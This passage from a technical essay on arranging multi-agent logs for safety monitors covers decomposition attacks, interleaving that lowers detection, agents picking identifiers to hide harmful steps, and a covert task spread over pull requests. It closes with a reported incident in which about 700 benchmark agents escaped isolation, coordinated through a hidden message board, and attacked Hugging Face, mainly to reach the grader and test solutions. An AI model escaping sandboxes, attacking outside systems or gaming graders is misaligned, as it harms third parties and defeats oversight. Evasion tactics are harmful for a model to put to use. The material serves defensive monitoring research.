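An agent's log doesn't always contain all the information the agent had. According to Anthropic, a subagent's conversation starts fresh unless the subagent is a *fork*, which branches from an existing conversation. A fork's block needs to include that earlier conversation, or the fork will seem to use information it was never given.

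Logs of long runs can have the opposite error and show messages that the agent no longer had in its context. When an agent's context fills up, the software may replace older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. By default, Scout reconstructs the full conversation across these points. Suppose A read a warning in B's note, the software compacted A's context into a summary that omitted the warning, and A then deployed. The reconstructed log would show A reading the warning and deploying anyway, even though the warning was no longer in its context when it deployed. A monitor looking for harm should probably read the full text, but one judging whether A was at fault also needs to know where each compaction happened and what the summary kept.

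### A harmful task split between agents

Pramod and colleagues make the main objection to reading each agent's log alone. The decomposition attacks in their benchmark split a harmful goal into 3 to 13 requests (median 7). They point out that an orchestrator could send each request to a different subagent, so the goal would be visible only when the logs are read together.

The phishing example in their benchmark shows how this could work. The user asks separately for a notice from the IT department, a new email account, a mailing to employees and a file of their replies. One subagent could write the notice and another could open the account, and both logs would look like ordinary office work. The subagent that collected the replies would find passwords in them, so its log might raise suspicion, but only after employees had sent their passwords.

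Pramod and colleagues compare a monitor that reads these logs one at a time to one that reads a single agent's conversation one message at a time. If a monitor needs earlier messages to recognize a request split across messages, it also needs the other agents' logs to recognize a request split between agents. The argument seems right, but it rests on definitions rather than a measurement, because their benchmark has only one central agent. It also applies only when the monitor reads each log in a separate call. Blocks and nesting, like the union sorted by time, put all the logs into one input, though the monitor still has to connect steps that may be far apart.

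Pramod and colleagues suggest that the orchestrator's log is the natural one to watch, because it contains every request the orchestrator sent. This is a good choice for a monitor that can't read everything. In the phishing example, the four requests would appear in one short log, and a monitor could recognize the plan before any subagent carried it out.

The suggestion works only if one agent assigns all the work. A subagent can divide its assignment among further subagents. Its requests to them would appear in its own log and not in the orchestrator's, so the monitor should read the log of every agent that delegates. Agents that coordinate through a shared file may have no orchestrator.

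Watching the orchestrator in the worked log wouldn't help. Its instructions were to deploy a build, test it and quiet an alert, and they were harmless both separately and together. The trouble came from what A and B did while carrying them out, and the monitor has to read both logs together to find all of it.

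## Grouping by task thread

Grouping by task thread puts events that serve the same piece of work in one block. B's failed test and A's deployment concern the same build, so they appear together, whereas grouping by agent would separate them. The operator usually sorts the events within each thread by time. Deciding which thread an event belongs to is difficult because an event can serve two pieces of work or none.

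### The worked log in threads

The orchestrator assigned two pieces of work: getting a tested build deployed and quieting an alert. Its own two events concern both, so they can go at the beginning and end of the text, with the threads between them:

| Thread | Events |
|---|---|
| Deployment | B1 (4) a test fails; A1 (6) packages the build; A2 (15) reads the file; A3 (18) deploys; A4 (42) reports "deployed, no errors seen" |
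| Alert | B2 (10) mutes the alert; B3 (12) writes "one test fails; alert muted"; B4 (40) unmutes the alert; B5 (45) reports "alert fixed" |

F1 is easy to see because the deployment thread starts with a failed test, followed by a deployment. F2 is visible if the log includes the contents of the file that A read.

The alert thread looks like routine work. B had instructions to quiet a noisy alert, and it muted the alert, left a note, unmuted the alert and reported success. Only the note mentions a failed test. The note shows that B knew about the failure by 12 seconds, but not that B had seen the test fail before muting the alert. To find F4, the monitor has to notice that the same agent appears in the first line of both threads. To find F3, it has to compare the deployment time with the times of the muting and unmuting. It can do neither if it reads each thread in a separate call.

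Once the log links B's note to A's read, no order of the two blocks is consistent with the happened-before relation. If the deployment thread comes first, A appears to read the note before B writes it. If the alert thread comes first, B appears to mute the alert before running the tests.

### Events that belong to several threads

B3 is in the alert thread, but it also reports the failed test, so it could just as well go in the deployment thread. Moving it there would remove the alert thread's only sign that anything was wrong. If the operator copies B3 into both threads, the monitor may treat the copies as two separate notes from B.

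Researchers in process mining, who use event logs to study how organizations work, have the same problem with business records. Their traditional methods assume that each event belongs to exactly one case, such as a customer's order. But one event can concern an order, several items and a delivery. An *object-centric event log* therefore lists every object that each event concerns. To use the traditional methods on such a log, an analyst has to *flatten* it by choosing one type of object as the case and making a separate sequence of events for each object of that type.

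According to *Advancements and Challenges in Object-Centric Process Mining* (2023), a review of the field, van der Aalst described three problems with flattening in 2019. *Discovering Object-Centric Petri Nets* (2020) defines them formally, and illustrates them with orders, items and delivery routes:

- *Deficiency*: an event refers to no object of the chosen type, so it disappears. In the example, choosing either the order or the route as the case removes half the events.
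- *Convergence*: an event refers to two or more objects of the chosen type, so flattening copies it. Choosing the item as the case turns one "place order" event into three.
- *Divergence*: two events refer to the same object of the chosen type but to different objects of another type. If an order has ten items and the order is the case, events about all ten items end up in one sequence.

Divergence makes unrelated events look like consecutive steps. *A Framework for Extracting and Encoding Features from Object-Centric Event Data* (2022) gives the example of picking an item and paying for the order, where the original data don't require either to come first.

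All three can occur in agent logs. Convergence occurs in the worked log because O1, B3 and O2 each concern both threads, so copying them into each thread turns 11 events into 14. Divergence would occur if one thread covered the release of ten services and agents tested and deployed each service once. Only 10 of the thread's 100 pairs of a test and a deployment would concern the same service. A monitor that reads "test fails" just before "deploys" could easily flag an agent for deploying a broken service when the failed test belonged to a different one.

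Deficiency is probably the worst of the three for a monitor. If the operator groups the worked log by ticket, and only the deployment has a ticket, then B2, B4 and B5 belong to no thread, so the monitor never reads that B muted the alert. In the review's business example, a purchase request that never leads to an order goes unnoticed when the order is the case. Similarly, an agent is unlikely to have a ticket for something nobody asked for, and the monitor most needs to see those actions. The operator should therefore keep a block for events without a thread.

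*Defining Cases and Variants for Object-Centric Event Data* (2022) avoids flattening by making each case a graph instead of a sequence. This also preserves concurrency, which is lost when an analyst flattens the graph, as *Discovering High-Quality Process Models Despite Data Scarcity* (2023) notes. A monitor that reads plain text still needs a sequence, but the operator can record events the way object-centric logs do. B3 could appear once, labeled as concerning both the build and the alert. The labels still have to be right, and *Filtering and Sampling Object-Centric Event Logs* (2022) notes that even logs extracted in the object-centric format sometimes have convergence and divergence problems.

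### Recorded identifiers

The easiest way to assign threads is to use an identifier the log already contains, such as one for a conversation, ticket, code branch or file. *LogSD* (2024), a paper on finding faults in computer logs, calls a similar method session-based partitioning, which uses an identifier to group the messages from a series of related operations. The alternative is to divide the log into windows of a fixed duration, such as an hour, or a fixed number of messages, such as 100. Windows need no identifier, but they mix unrelated work and can split one task between windows.

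An identifier can also be too broad or too narrow. A ticket called "release" might cover everything in the worked log. Grouping by branch would split a job into two threads if an agent opened a second branch for it. Grouping by file would connect B3 and A2 but leave out the deployment.

Agents may also be able to choose their own identifiers. An agent that names its branches or decides which ticket to cite could put a harmful step in a harmless thread. Identifiers that the surrounding software assigns are safer, but an agent could still spread a harmful task over several genuine threads. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread a covert task over several pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes. Only a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught the task; giving a monitor more of the history was not enough. If the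 operator made each pull request a thread and judged it separately, each judgment would cover only one piece of the covert task.

### Inferring threads from the text

If the log has no suitable identifier, a classifier can try to infer the threads. A similar problem arises in online chat, where several conversations can share one channel at the same time. Separating them is called *conversation disentanglement* or *dialogue disentanglement*. Early programs looked for signs that one message replied to another, such as shared words, a short time gap or a mention of the other speaker's name. They then joined the linked messages into conversations. Neural networks trained on human-annotated chats later did better. The first attempts with large language models did much worse than those networks.

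Takada and Mori (2026), in *Rethinking Dialogue Disentanglement for LLMs via Dialogue-Level Assignment and Subsequent Context*, improved the language models' results by changing the text they read and the question they answered. Their method works through the chat in order of time:

1. The software shows the model the recent messages, already grouped into the conversations it has identified so far. For each conversation it also gives the participants and the time since the last message.
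2. It shows the model the next message to classify, together with some of the messages that follow it.
3. The model assigns the message to one of the existing conversations or starts a new one.
4. The software updates the groups and moves on to the next message.

An early mistake can therefore affect later decisions, because it changes the groups that the model reads.

Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026), in *APO-DD*, used the same approach with Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. They had a second model search for better prompts. Both papers tested their methods on the same 5,000 messages from a chat about the Ubuntu operating system:

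| Method | Messages in the right conversation (%) | Score for exact conversations |
|---|---|---|
| DiHRL, a trained neural network | 84.2 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.3 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.9 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.8 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompt refined by hand | 74.2 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompt found by search | 84.8 | 43.2 |

The first column of figures shows how many messages the predicted and real conversations share after each predicted conversation is matched with at most one real one. The second is an F1 score that combines the percentage of predicted conversations that are exactly right with the percentage of real conversations recovered exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 64% of the real conversations exactly, so more than a third had at least one missing or extra message. The Gemini and GPT models date from 2025 and were run only once each, and newer models may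 well do better.

How the chat was presented mattered a lot. In a preliminary test on 500 messages, GPT-4.1 had to pick the one earlier message that each new message answered, without seeing later messages, and it recovered no conversation exactly. With Takada and Mori's method, its F1 score was 31.4. The comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of grouping the earlier messages. In tests on four open models, the best version of the method differed from model to model.

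Takada and colleagues found that changing only the chat format improved Qwen's results under all four versions of the method, while changing only the instructions did not always help. However, most of the formats that helped Qwen made another model, Gemma-4-12B, do worse than it had with the simple starting prompt. An operator who switches models should therefore test the classifier again.

Agent logs may be easier to separate into threads than chats because many events name a file, a branch or a tool, but related events may be further apart. In 47,500 messages from the Ubuntu chat, 90% of replies came within 11 messages of the message they answered, and 99% within 49. With ten equally active agents, a window of 50 events would contain only about five from each.

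The method also requires a lot of computation. Takada and colleagues show the model 50 earlier messages and 15 later ones for each decision, so the model processes each message up to 66 times. For a log of 1,000 events with 200 tokens each, it processes about 13 million tokens, compared with 200,000 for a monitor that reads the log once.

B3 is also hard to group because B's note belongs in two threads. Takada and Mori define the task as a strict partition, in which every message belongs to exactly one conversation, so a classifier built this way has to put the note in only one thread. An operator could instead ask the model to list every thread an event belongs to, but the chat results don't show how accurate those lists would be.

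### Sessions and windows in older log analysis

*Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) compared neural networks that look for faults in computer logs. On BGL, a supercomputer log, the networks were more accurate when messages were grouped by session than when they were cut into fixed windows. The paper suggests that messages from one run of a program are related in many ways that the networks can use.

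Window size also affected the results. With windows of 100 messages, F1 scores on BGL fell by between 4.84% and 50.31%, depending on the network. On Spirit, another log, two networks did best with windows of 100 messages, while the others did best with half-hour windows. A researcher who tried only one size could therefore have misjudged which network was better. *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) found only nine studies that tested the effect of fixed window sizes, and only two of them did so for every technique they compared.

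These results give some reason to expect that grouping will matter for monitors of agents, but they are little evidence of how much. The networks learned from logs of ordinary software, whereas a language model can apply general knowledge to a log it has never seen. Changing from windows to sessions also changes what the network has to judge, because a one-hour window and a session contain different messages. The share of windows that contain faults may also differ from the share of sessions that do, so the scores don't measure the effect of the arrangement alone.

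### What interleaving costs a monitor

Grouping by thread might help most when harmless work separates the steps of an attack. Chen and colleagues (2025) put an unrelated, harmless request after every harmful one and found that this made attacks harder to recognize. Their dataset, DecomposedHarm, also supplied the decomposition attacks in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark.

In *decomposition_hard*, the interleaved part of the benchmark, Pramod and colleagues gave each gap between harmful requests a 50% chance of being filled. The median attack has six such gaps, so it gets three insertions on average. Mean conversation length rose from 30.4 to 42.1 messages.

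The next table shows how many attacks three monitors caught when they could raise false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations. All three used Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The figures for interleaved attacks are calculated from the published results for uninterrupted attacks and for both kinds combined.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Uninterrupted attacks caught | Interleaved attacks caught |
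|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 80.7% | about 76% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the tasks together | 97.5% | about 94% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the agent's current action | 95.3% | about 93% |

The monitor that judged the tasks together missed about 6% of the interleaved attacks, more than twice the 2.5% it missed among the uninterrupted ones. Across the ten Gemma monitors that could stay within the 10% limit on false alarms, the share of attacks caught fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. Their ability to rank harmful conversations above harmless ones hardly changed.

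Interleaving may not have caused all of this loss. The monitor in the first row reads one message at a time, so it never sees whether the harmful requests are next to each other, but it still lost about as much as the monitor that judged the tasks together. One likely reason is that Pramod and colleagues had a model regenerate the agent's replies for the interleaved version, so the two versions differ in more than the inserted requests.

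Other features of the test may understate how much interleaving hurts detection. The harmless conversations used for comparison had no insertions and averaged only 27.6 messages, so the monitor had more chances to raise an alarm on the interleaved attacks. The insertions were also about half as frequent as in Chen and colleagues' version.

Another monitor works in two stages. One model call extracts quotes relevant to whether the agent is acting suspiciously, and a second call judges those quotes without seeing the rest of the conversation. Extracting quotes could remove much of the harmless material without assigning threads, but this monitor also caught fewer of the interleaved attacks.

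Grouping by thread would put the harmful requests next to each other again, but only if they all had the right label. Pramod and colleagues did not test this, since none of their monitors grouped requests by task. If a classifier labelled 90% of requests correctly and its errors were independent, it would label all seven requests of the median attack correctly only 48% of the time (0.9^7). A monitor may not need all seven to detect the attack, but a missing request could be the one that reveals the purpose of the others.

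The wording of requests doesn't always show which ones belong together. In 94 of the 582 interleaved conversations, two neighbouring requests are almost identical, often because the harmful and harmless tasks begin with the same kind of search.

A classifier could also separate requests that belong together. In the phishing example, the notice, the email account and the mailing look like separate office tasks. If the classifier put each in its own thread, the attack would be harder to recognize than in the original order. The classifier would have to recognize the plan to group them by their common purpose, and that is the monitor's job.

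The objects the requests share may be a better guide. The agent sends the phishing email from the account it created earlier, saves the employees' passwords in a file, and later reads that file to log in to the company's portal. An operator could link these steps through the account and the file without knowing the user's goal.

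## Combining orders and choosing between them

None of the four orders makes every fact in the worked log easy to find. The table below compares them for a monitor that reads all the events in one input. It assumes accurate clocks, a recorded link from B's note to A's read, and a log that keeps the contents of the file A read. "Position" means that the arrangement of the lines shows the fact. The other entries name what the monitor needs in order to connect lines that are far apart or out of order.

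| Order | F1: failing build deployed | F2: A had read the note | F3: alert muted at deployment | F4: same agent saw the failure and muted the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock | Position | Position | Position | Agent names |
| Causal, arbitrary tie-breaks | Position | Position | Timestamps (position in 12 of 45 sequences) | Agent names (position in 35 of 45) |
| Agent blocks | Position | Position | Timestamps | Position |
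| Task threads | Position | Position | Timestamps | Agent names |

A text loses a fact if it omits the timestamps or agent names that the table lists for that fact. If the monitor reads each agent in a separate call, as Inspect Scout does, it loses F3 even with timestamps. But if one text contains all the events and every line gives the agent, the time and any recorded link, a careful reader can find all four facts whatever order the events are in. The order then affects only how much the reader has to search.

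### Agent blocks with times and links

An operator can therefore arrange the text in one order and include the information needed for the other orders on each line. In agent blocks, for example, A's read could appear as "A2 (15 s) reads the note, version written in B3 (12 s)". Kitaoka and colleagues used blocks with timestamps, but they chose this layout based on an informal impression and didn't test it against others.

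Causal links don't reveal F3, but a program can use the timestamps to supply the missing connection. It can print B's last event before the deployment and its first event after, as in "B3 (12 s), B4 (40 s)". With 20 agents, each such note needs 19 pairs of events, so it makes sense to print one only beside actions with outside effects, such as deployments, payments and emails.

Cross-references need fixed event numbers, and the numbers may help even on their own. *DoVer* (2025) added explicit step numbers to the log and a short reminder of the annotators' rules to the prompt. GPT-4o then named the exact step that caused the failure in 24% of runs, up from 6%. Because the two changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show how much the step numbers contributed.

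The closest test of a combined layout also comes from failure attribution. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) gave a model a brief chronological overview of the whole run, followed by detailed records of selected steps. Each record can point to related steps by other agents. The software replaces repeated passages of 12 or more words in these records with references to earlier copies.

They tested this layout on the 184 runs of Who&When and the 1,140 runs of LongRCA, a benchmark whose runs average 156 steps. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model found the exact step.

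| Input | Who&When, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Who&When, GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | LongRCA, GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text of all steps | 36.96 | 39.13 | 17.89 | 19.30 |
| Original text of selected steps | 40.22 | 43.48 | 19.30 | 20.35 |
| New layout, all steps | 39.13 | 42.39 | 19.65 | 20.70 |
| New layout, selected steps | 44.57 | 46.74 | 21.84 | 23.60 |

With all steps included, the new layout raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.3 points. The gains are small (2.2 points on Who&When is four runs), but they appear with both models on both benchmarks. On LongRCA, the complete method used less than half as many tokens as the original text.

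The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the cross-references, the overview and the shortening of long tool outputs. It also doesn't compare orders, because the detailed records stay in chronological order. Every run had failed, as in the other failure-attribution experiments.

One of CoLFA's rules would also cause problems in a concurrent log. The software links a step to the one before it when the two come from different agents, which is reasonable when agents take turns. But in the worked log, five of the eight switches between agents in wall-clock order are between concurrent events, so the rule would add five links where neither event could have influenced the other.

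### Causal order with timestamps as the tie-break

A causal sort that breaks ties by timestamp is probably the best choice for an interleaved text, because it changes wall-clock order only when needed to put a recorded cause before its effect.

It also shows where the clocks conflict with the links. With B's clock seven seconds fast, the timestamps in the sorted worked log are 0, 6, 11, 17, 19, 15, 18, 42, 47, 52, 50. They go backwards at A's read of B's note (from 19 to 15) and at the orchestrator's reply to B's report (from 52 to 50).

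A backward step always means that a timestamp contradicts a link. The sort chooses the earliest event that is ready, so it placed the read, stamped 15, after the note, stamped 19, only because the log links the note to the read. Conversely, if any link runs from a later timestamp to an earlier one, the printed times must go backwards somewhere between the two events. A program can find every backward step and print a warning there, for example "clock conflict: this read followed the note". Either a clock or the link is wrong, and the monitor should have that warning before it accuses anyone.

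Foldvik's format avoids these conflicts by requiring timestamps to agree with the recorded causes. Logs from machines with separate clocks won't always meet that requirement.

### Reading each agent first, then a joint view

If the logs are too long for one input, the monitor can read them one at a time and select events for a second, joint reading. In the worked log, it might select A2, A3 and A4 from A's log and B1 to B4 from B's. Those seven events, sorted by time, contain all four facts.

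The hard part is choosing which events to include in the joint view. The orchestrator told B to quiet a noisy alert, so a monitor that reads only B's log could skip the muting and unmuting as routine. The joint view would then contain a note that mentions a muted alert, but not who muted it or when it was unmuted. Selecting events by type is therefore safer than selecting them by how suspicious they look. The selection should include changes to anything shared, actions with outside effects, and reads of other agents' work.

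A program could make part of the selection from recorded file accesses, as Pilditch and colleagues did when they matched reads with earlier writes by other agents. However, 614 of their 922 links concerned the folder that held the research manuscript, so a selection based on links alone would be mostly drafts and reviews. In the worked log, the only file link connects B3 to A2, so such a selection would leave out both the muting and the deployment.

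CoLFA works backwards from the end of the run. It keeps every step by the agent that acted last, then follows handoffs and distinctive repeated text to steps by other agents. On the 1,032 multi-agent runs of LongRCA, it selected about half of each run's steps on average, and the selection contained the decisive error in 78.9% of runs. The same number of steps taken from the end of the log contained it in only 52.1%. The model had to pick the decisive error from the selected steps, so it could not answer correctly in the other 21.1% of runs.

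A monitor would probably lose more this way, since a harmful action doesn't have to contribute to the final result. An agent that copies passwords while it writes a report leaves no trace of the theft in the report. Even in the worked log, CoLFA's rules would select little more than the launch, the two subagents' reports and the closing message, unless one of the reports repeated a distinctive number, name or quotation from earlier. The orchestrator's file contains exactly those four events. The overview would still mention the other events briefly.

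### Several readings of the same log

An operator who can have the monitor read the full log more than once can use a different order each time. Wall-clock order and agent blocks are the obvious pair, because together they show all four facts by position. The operator also needs a rule for cases where the readings lead to different conclusions.

Suppose that each reading wrongly flags 2% of harmless logs and catches 80% of harmful ones, and that the readings err independently. Four readings then give these results:

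| Rule | Harmless logs flagged | Harmful logs caught |
|---|---|---|
| One reading only | 2% | 80% |
| Flag if any of the four flags | 7.8% | 99.8% |
| Flag if at least two flag | 0.2% | 97.3% |
| Flag if at least three flag | 0.003% | 81.9% |
| Flag only if all four flag | 0.00002% | 41.0% |

The any-flag rule raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 7.8% (1 − 0.98^4). Requiring all four to agree removes nearly every false alarm but misses more than half of the harmful logs.

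The middle rules look excellent only because the readings are assumed to be independent. The same model reads the same events each time, so a harmless log that looks alarming in one order will often look alarming in another. If the model made the same mistakes in every order, every rule would give 2% and 80% and use four times the compute.

Majority voting has a further problem when the readings use different orders. If only the wall-clock reading reveals F3, the other readings miss it for a systematic reason, and the vote would overrule the correct reading. *HALLMARK* (2026) shows how large such a loss can be in detecting invented references in papers. Flagging references missing from at least one of three databases caught 83.5% of the invented ones but also flagged 72.9% of the genuine ones. A majority rule caught 41.7% and wrongly flagged 20.1%. Flagging only references missing from all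 three databases caught 25.1% and wrongly flagged 4.9%.

For monitors, it seems better to check a flag from any order. The model should cite the events behind each flag so that a second model call or a person can look them up in the original logs. This keeps facts that only one order shows, and only flagged logs need the extra work.

An operator could also average the monitor's scores over several orders and set the alarm threshold using harmless logs. Pramod and colleagues average over repeated readings instead. Their monitor scores the same text several times from 1 to 10, and they raise an alarm if the mean reaches a threshold. But if one order makes the harm obvious and three hide it, scores of 9, 2, 2 and 2 average 3.75, which is lower than the average for a vaguely suspicious log that scores 4 every time. Keeping the highest score avoids this but brings back the false alarms of the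 any-flag rule.

### What agreement achieves

Bounite and Iklassov studied judges that authorize tool calls, whose decisions often changed when the fields of a request were reordered. They measured the effect of requiring a judge to give the same answer across different orders. In their method, software shuffles the fields with a secret key, so whoever submits the request can't choose the order. The judge reads three shuffled versions, and if it gives the same answer each time, that answer becomes the decision. Otherwise the system abstains, and either a person decides or the software denies the action.

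They estimated the results from the judges' recorded answers. For each of the 98 proposals, they repeatedly drew two separate sets of versions and counted a conflict whenever the two sets gave definite but different decisions.

| Judge | One version: conflicts | Majority of three: conflicts / abstentions | All three agree: conflicts / abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 2% / 0% | 0% / 5% |
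| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% | 5% / 0% | 0% / 10% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8% | 4% / 1% | 0% / 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 17% / 1% | 1% / 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 28% / 10% | 1% / 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 28% / 1% | 1% / 57% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 39% | 28% / 1% | 2% / 57% |

Requiring agreement cut conflicts from 3–47% of proposals to 0–2%, but it took three calls instead of one, and the system abstained on 5–65% of proposals. At 10,000 requests a day, people would have to decide between 500 and 6,500 of them. The majority rule abstains far less, but it also helps the weaker judges much less.

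A live test with Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. When asked directly, the judge gave different decisions for two orders of the same request in 41 of 98 cases. With three keyed versions and the agreement rule, the decision never depended on the submitted order, but about half of the decisions were abstentions.

The agreement rule makes the judge consistent, "though not necessarily right", as Bounite and Iklassov put it. In a log, consistency can be misleading. Suppose that a monitor reads the worked log in three causal orders, drawn at random from the 45 possible ones, with no timestamps, and treats each order as the true sequence when judging whether the alert was working. All three orders place the deployment inside the muted period only 2% of the time ((12/45)^3). They all place it outside 39% of the time ((33/45)^3), and the monitor then wrongly concludes from every reading that the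 alert was working. In the remaining 59% the readings disagree.

Printing the timestamps would help with F3 more than any number of such readings. The keyed shuffle could reorder agent blocks in a log or break ties between concurrent events, but it would have to keep each agent's steps in order.

### Why a fixed order isn't enough

Using one fixed, or canonical, order every time makes verdicts repeatable with a single reading, whereas three keyed versions need three. Sorting a request's fields into that order also stops the person who submits it from choosing the order. But for 2–48% of the proposals, depending on the judge, the decision in Bounite and Iklassov's canonical order differed from the one that most random orders produced.

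The fixed order also reproduces its own errors. If an operator always breaks ties in B's favour, a deterministic monitor without timestamps would get F3 wrong on every run, and the perfect agreement between runs would look like reliability. Similarly, when Pilditch and colleagues used a model to label file accesses, five repeated judgments were unanimous for 166 of 214 accesses, which they treat as evidence of stability and not of correctness.

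Some monitors can safely use any valid order. Bollig can fix an arbitrary linear extension when reasoning about his formal monitor because vector clocks identify which events are in the causal past of the current one. A language model receives the same events as text, and its verdict is not guaranteed to be the same for every linear extension.

### Which events share a chunk

When a log exceeds the monitor's context window (the most text it can take in at once), the order also affects which events the monitor can compare. Meridian Labs' Inspect Scout splits long logs into chunks that fill at most 80% of the window, so a 200,000-token window allows chunks of up to 160,000 tokens.

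Suppose that 20 equally active agents produce 100,000 tokens each, or two million in total. In time order, the combined log takes up 13 chunks. Each full chunk covers about 8% of the run for all 20 agents, with about 8,000 tokens from each. If the operator keeps each agent's log whole, there are 20 chunks, because two logs don't fit in one. Each chunk then covers one agent's entire run and contains nothing from the other agents' logs.

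Allowing cuts inside the agent blocks brings the number of chunks back to 13, but only 22 of the 190 possible pairs of agents then share a chunk, and the order of the blocks determines which ones. Grouping events by task thread can work better. If the same run consisted of 25 threads of 80,000 tokens, each chunk would hold two complete threads, including the events of every agent that worked on them.

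In time order, events separated by more than 8% of the run never share a chunk, and events separated by 4% share one about half the time, depending on where the cuts fall. Overlapping the chunks by half would guarantee that events up to 4% apart share a chunk, but it would require 24 chunks instead of 13. With a million-token window, the run would need only three chunks of up to 800,000 tokens, though systems with more agents would soon fill those too.

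By default, Scout uses the any-flag rule to combine the yes/no answers for the chunks of one agent's log. If an operator applied the same rule to the whole run and each harmless chunk had an independent 2% chance of being flagged, the monitor would flag 23% of harmless runs with 13 chunks and 33% of those with 20.

Reading the log both in time order and by agent takes 33 chunks. This brings together events that are close in time and events by the same agent, but not events by different agents at opposite ends of the run. For example, one agent's failed test early in the run and another agent's careless deployment much later would be in separate chunks. A joint view can cover this case if the selection is short enough. A selection of five percent of the two million tokens is 100,000 tokens, which fits in one chunk.

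### Testing the orders on one's own logs

Operators can test which order suits their own system by planting facts that a monitor should find:

1. Take harmless logs and add facts that involve more than one agent, such as F1 to F3, together with single-agent facts like F4 for comparison. Adjust the timestamps, file contents and later messages so that the log stays consistent.
2. Make a control for each log that differs in one detail. For F3, B could unmute the alert at 16 seconds, just before the deployment. For F2, A could read the file before B writes the note.
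3. Put every log into each of the four orders, with the same events, labels and timestamps. A program can check that the texts contain the same lines. Use several tie-breaks for the causal order and several block orders for the groupings.
4. Have the monitor read each text at least twice without changes, to measure the floor of random disagreement.
5. Compare detection, false alarms on the controls, and changes of verdict, separately for each type of fact.

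Running 50 planted logs and 50 controls in four orders, with two readings of each text, takes 800 monitor calls, plus those for the additional tie-breaks and block orders. A second set without timestamps would show how much the monitor relies on them. Some logs should have faulty clocks, so that wall-clock order and a causal order with timestamp tie-breaks give different texts.

The monitor should list the events behind each alarm. Otherwise it could get credit for detecting F3 when it had only detected the failed test.

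A comparison of two orders should use the logs on which their results differ. Suppose the monitor catches 12 planted facts only in wall-clock order and 3 only in agent blocks. An exact McNemar test, which Bounite and Iklassov use for such paired results, gives a p-value of 0.035. But four orders make six pairs, and after a standard correction for six comparisons the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.008. A split of 12 to 3 is therefore not enough, though 13 to 2 would be. The comparisons and the correction should be chosen before the monitor runs.

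Failed calls need their own category. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the model's software rejected every request, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%, as if the agent had resisted every attack. Similarly, a monitor that refuses a log or runs out of input space hasn't found the log harmless. If one order produces longer texts and more failed calls, counting those calls as "no harm found" would make that order look worse at detection and better at avoiding false alarms.

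## How investigators read the logs of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

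*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at the research organization METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of model calls, which OpenAI provided free. Their investigation was retrospective and didn't compare serializations, so it can't establish which order suits a monitor best. But it does show what investigators could learn from each arrangement of logs that were far too long for anyone to read.

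### Two sets of records

The first set had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long. If they averaged three million tokens, the set would fill about 3,900 windows of a million tokens each. One window would cover about two minutes of the six days from 7 to 12 July if the transcripts were merged in wall-clock order, or about a third of one agent's run if they were grouped by agent.

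The second set was a copy of the message board, which the agents had built inside a package repository (a server from which they could install software) by using directory names as messages. The copy had 1.2 million entries, but at least 87% of them were fragments of files, because agents had to split each file across many short entries (179 on average). After the investigators grouped the fragments, over 70,000 messages and files remained. To estimate how often agents sent files, the investigators divided each fragment's weight by the number of fragments in its file, so that one large file would not look like a burst of conversation.

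### Reading one agent at a time

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts separately:

1. For each context window in the dataset, the model listed the entries that showed a particular behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face. It explained each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
2. An analysis agent, also based on GPT-5.6 Sol, read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others. It searched some of the original transcripts for context and wrote up its conclusions.
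3. The investigators checked as much as they could by hand.

They repeated this for twelve behaviours. The sweep for attacks on Hugging Face produced the figure of about 700 participants.

The transcripts also contained the agents' reasons for joining the attack. An analysis agent examined 100 agents that joined during the hour with the most new participants and found that 97 were interested in the scorer, the program that would grade their tasks, and 89 wanted task solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. These figures are rough because the two motives were often hard to separate and the investigators had no time to check the analysis agent's labels carefully.

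Working from its own records, Hugging Face had described the attack differently. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, and attributes the attack to one "autonomous agent framework". Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later reconstruction by the company, which groups about 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. In it, the company still refers to a single agent and says that the agent wanted to steal the test solutions.

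That reconstruction used code sandbox logs, and Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had shared a sandbox. A shared machine's log can record the order of commands without showing how many agents issued them or why.

An agent's transcript can be misleading too, because it contains the agent's mistaken beliefs. The agent that founded the main message board seems to have thought many others had discovered messaging independently, when its own messages had inspired them. It also didn't know that other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. A monitor that read only this transcript could easily repeat both mistakes.

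### Estimating the time of each action

The transcripts listed each agent's actions in order, but gave only approximate times for the start and end of the run. OpenAI said that it couldn't recover the time of every action within the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore estimated the times from the transcripts:

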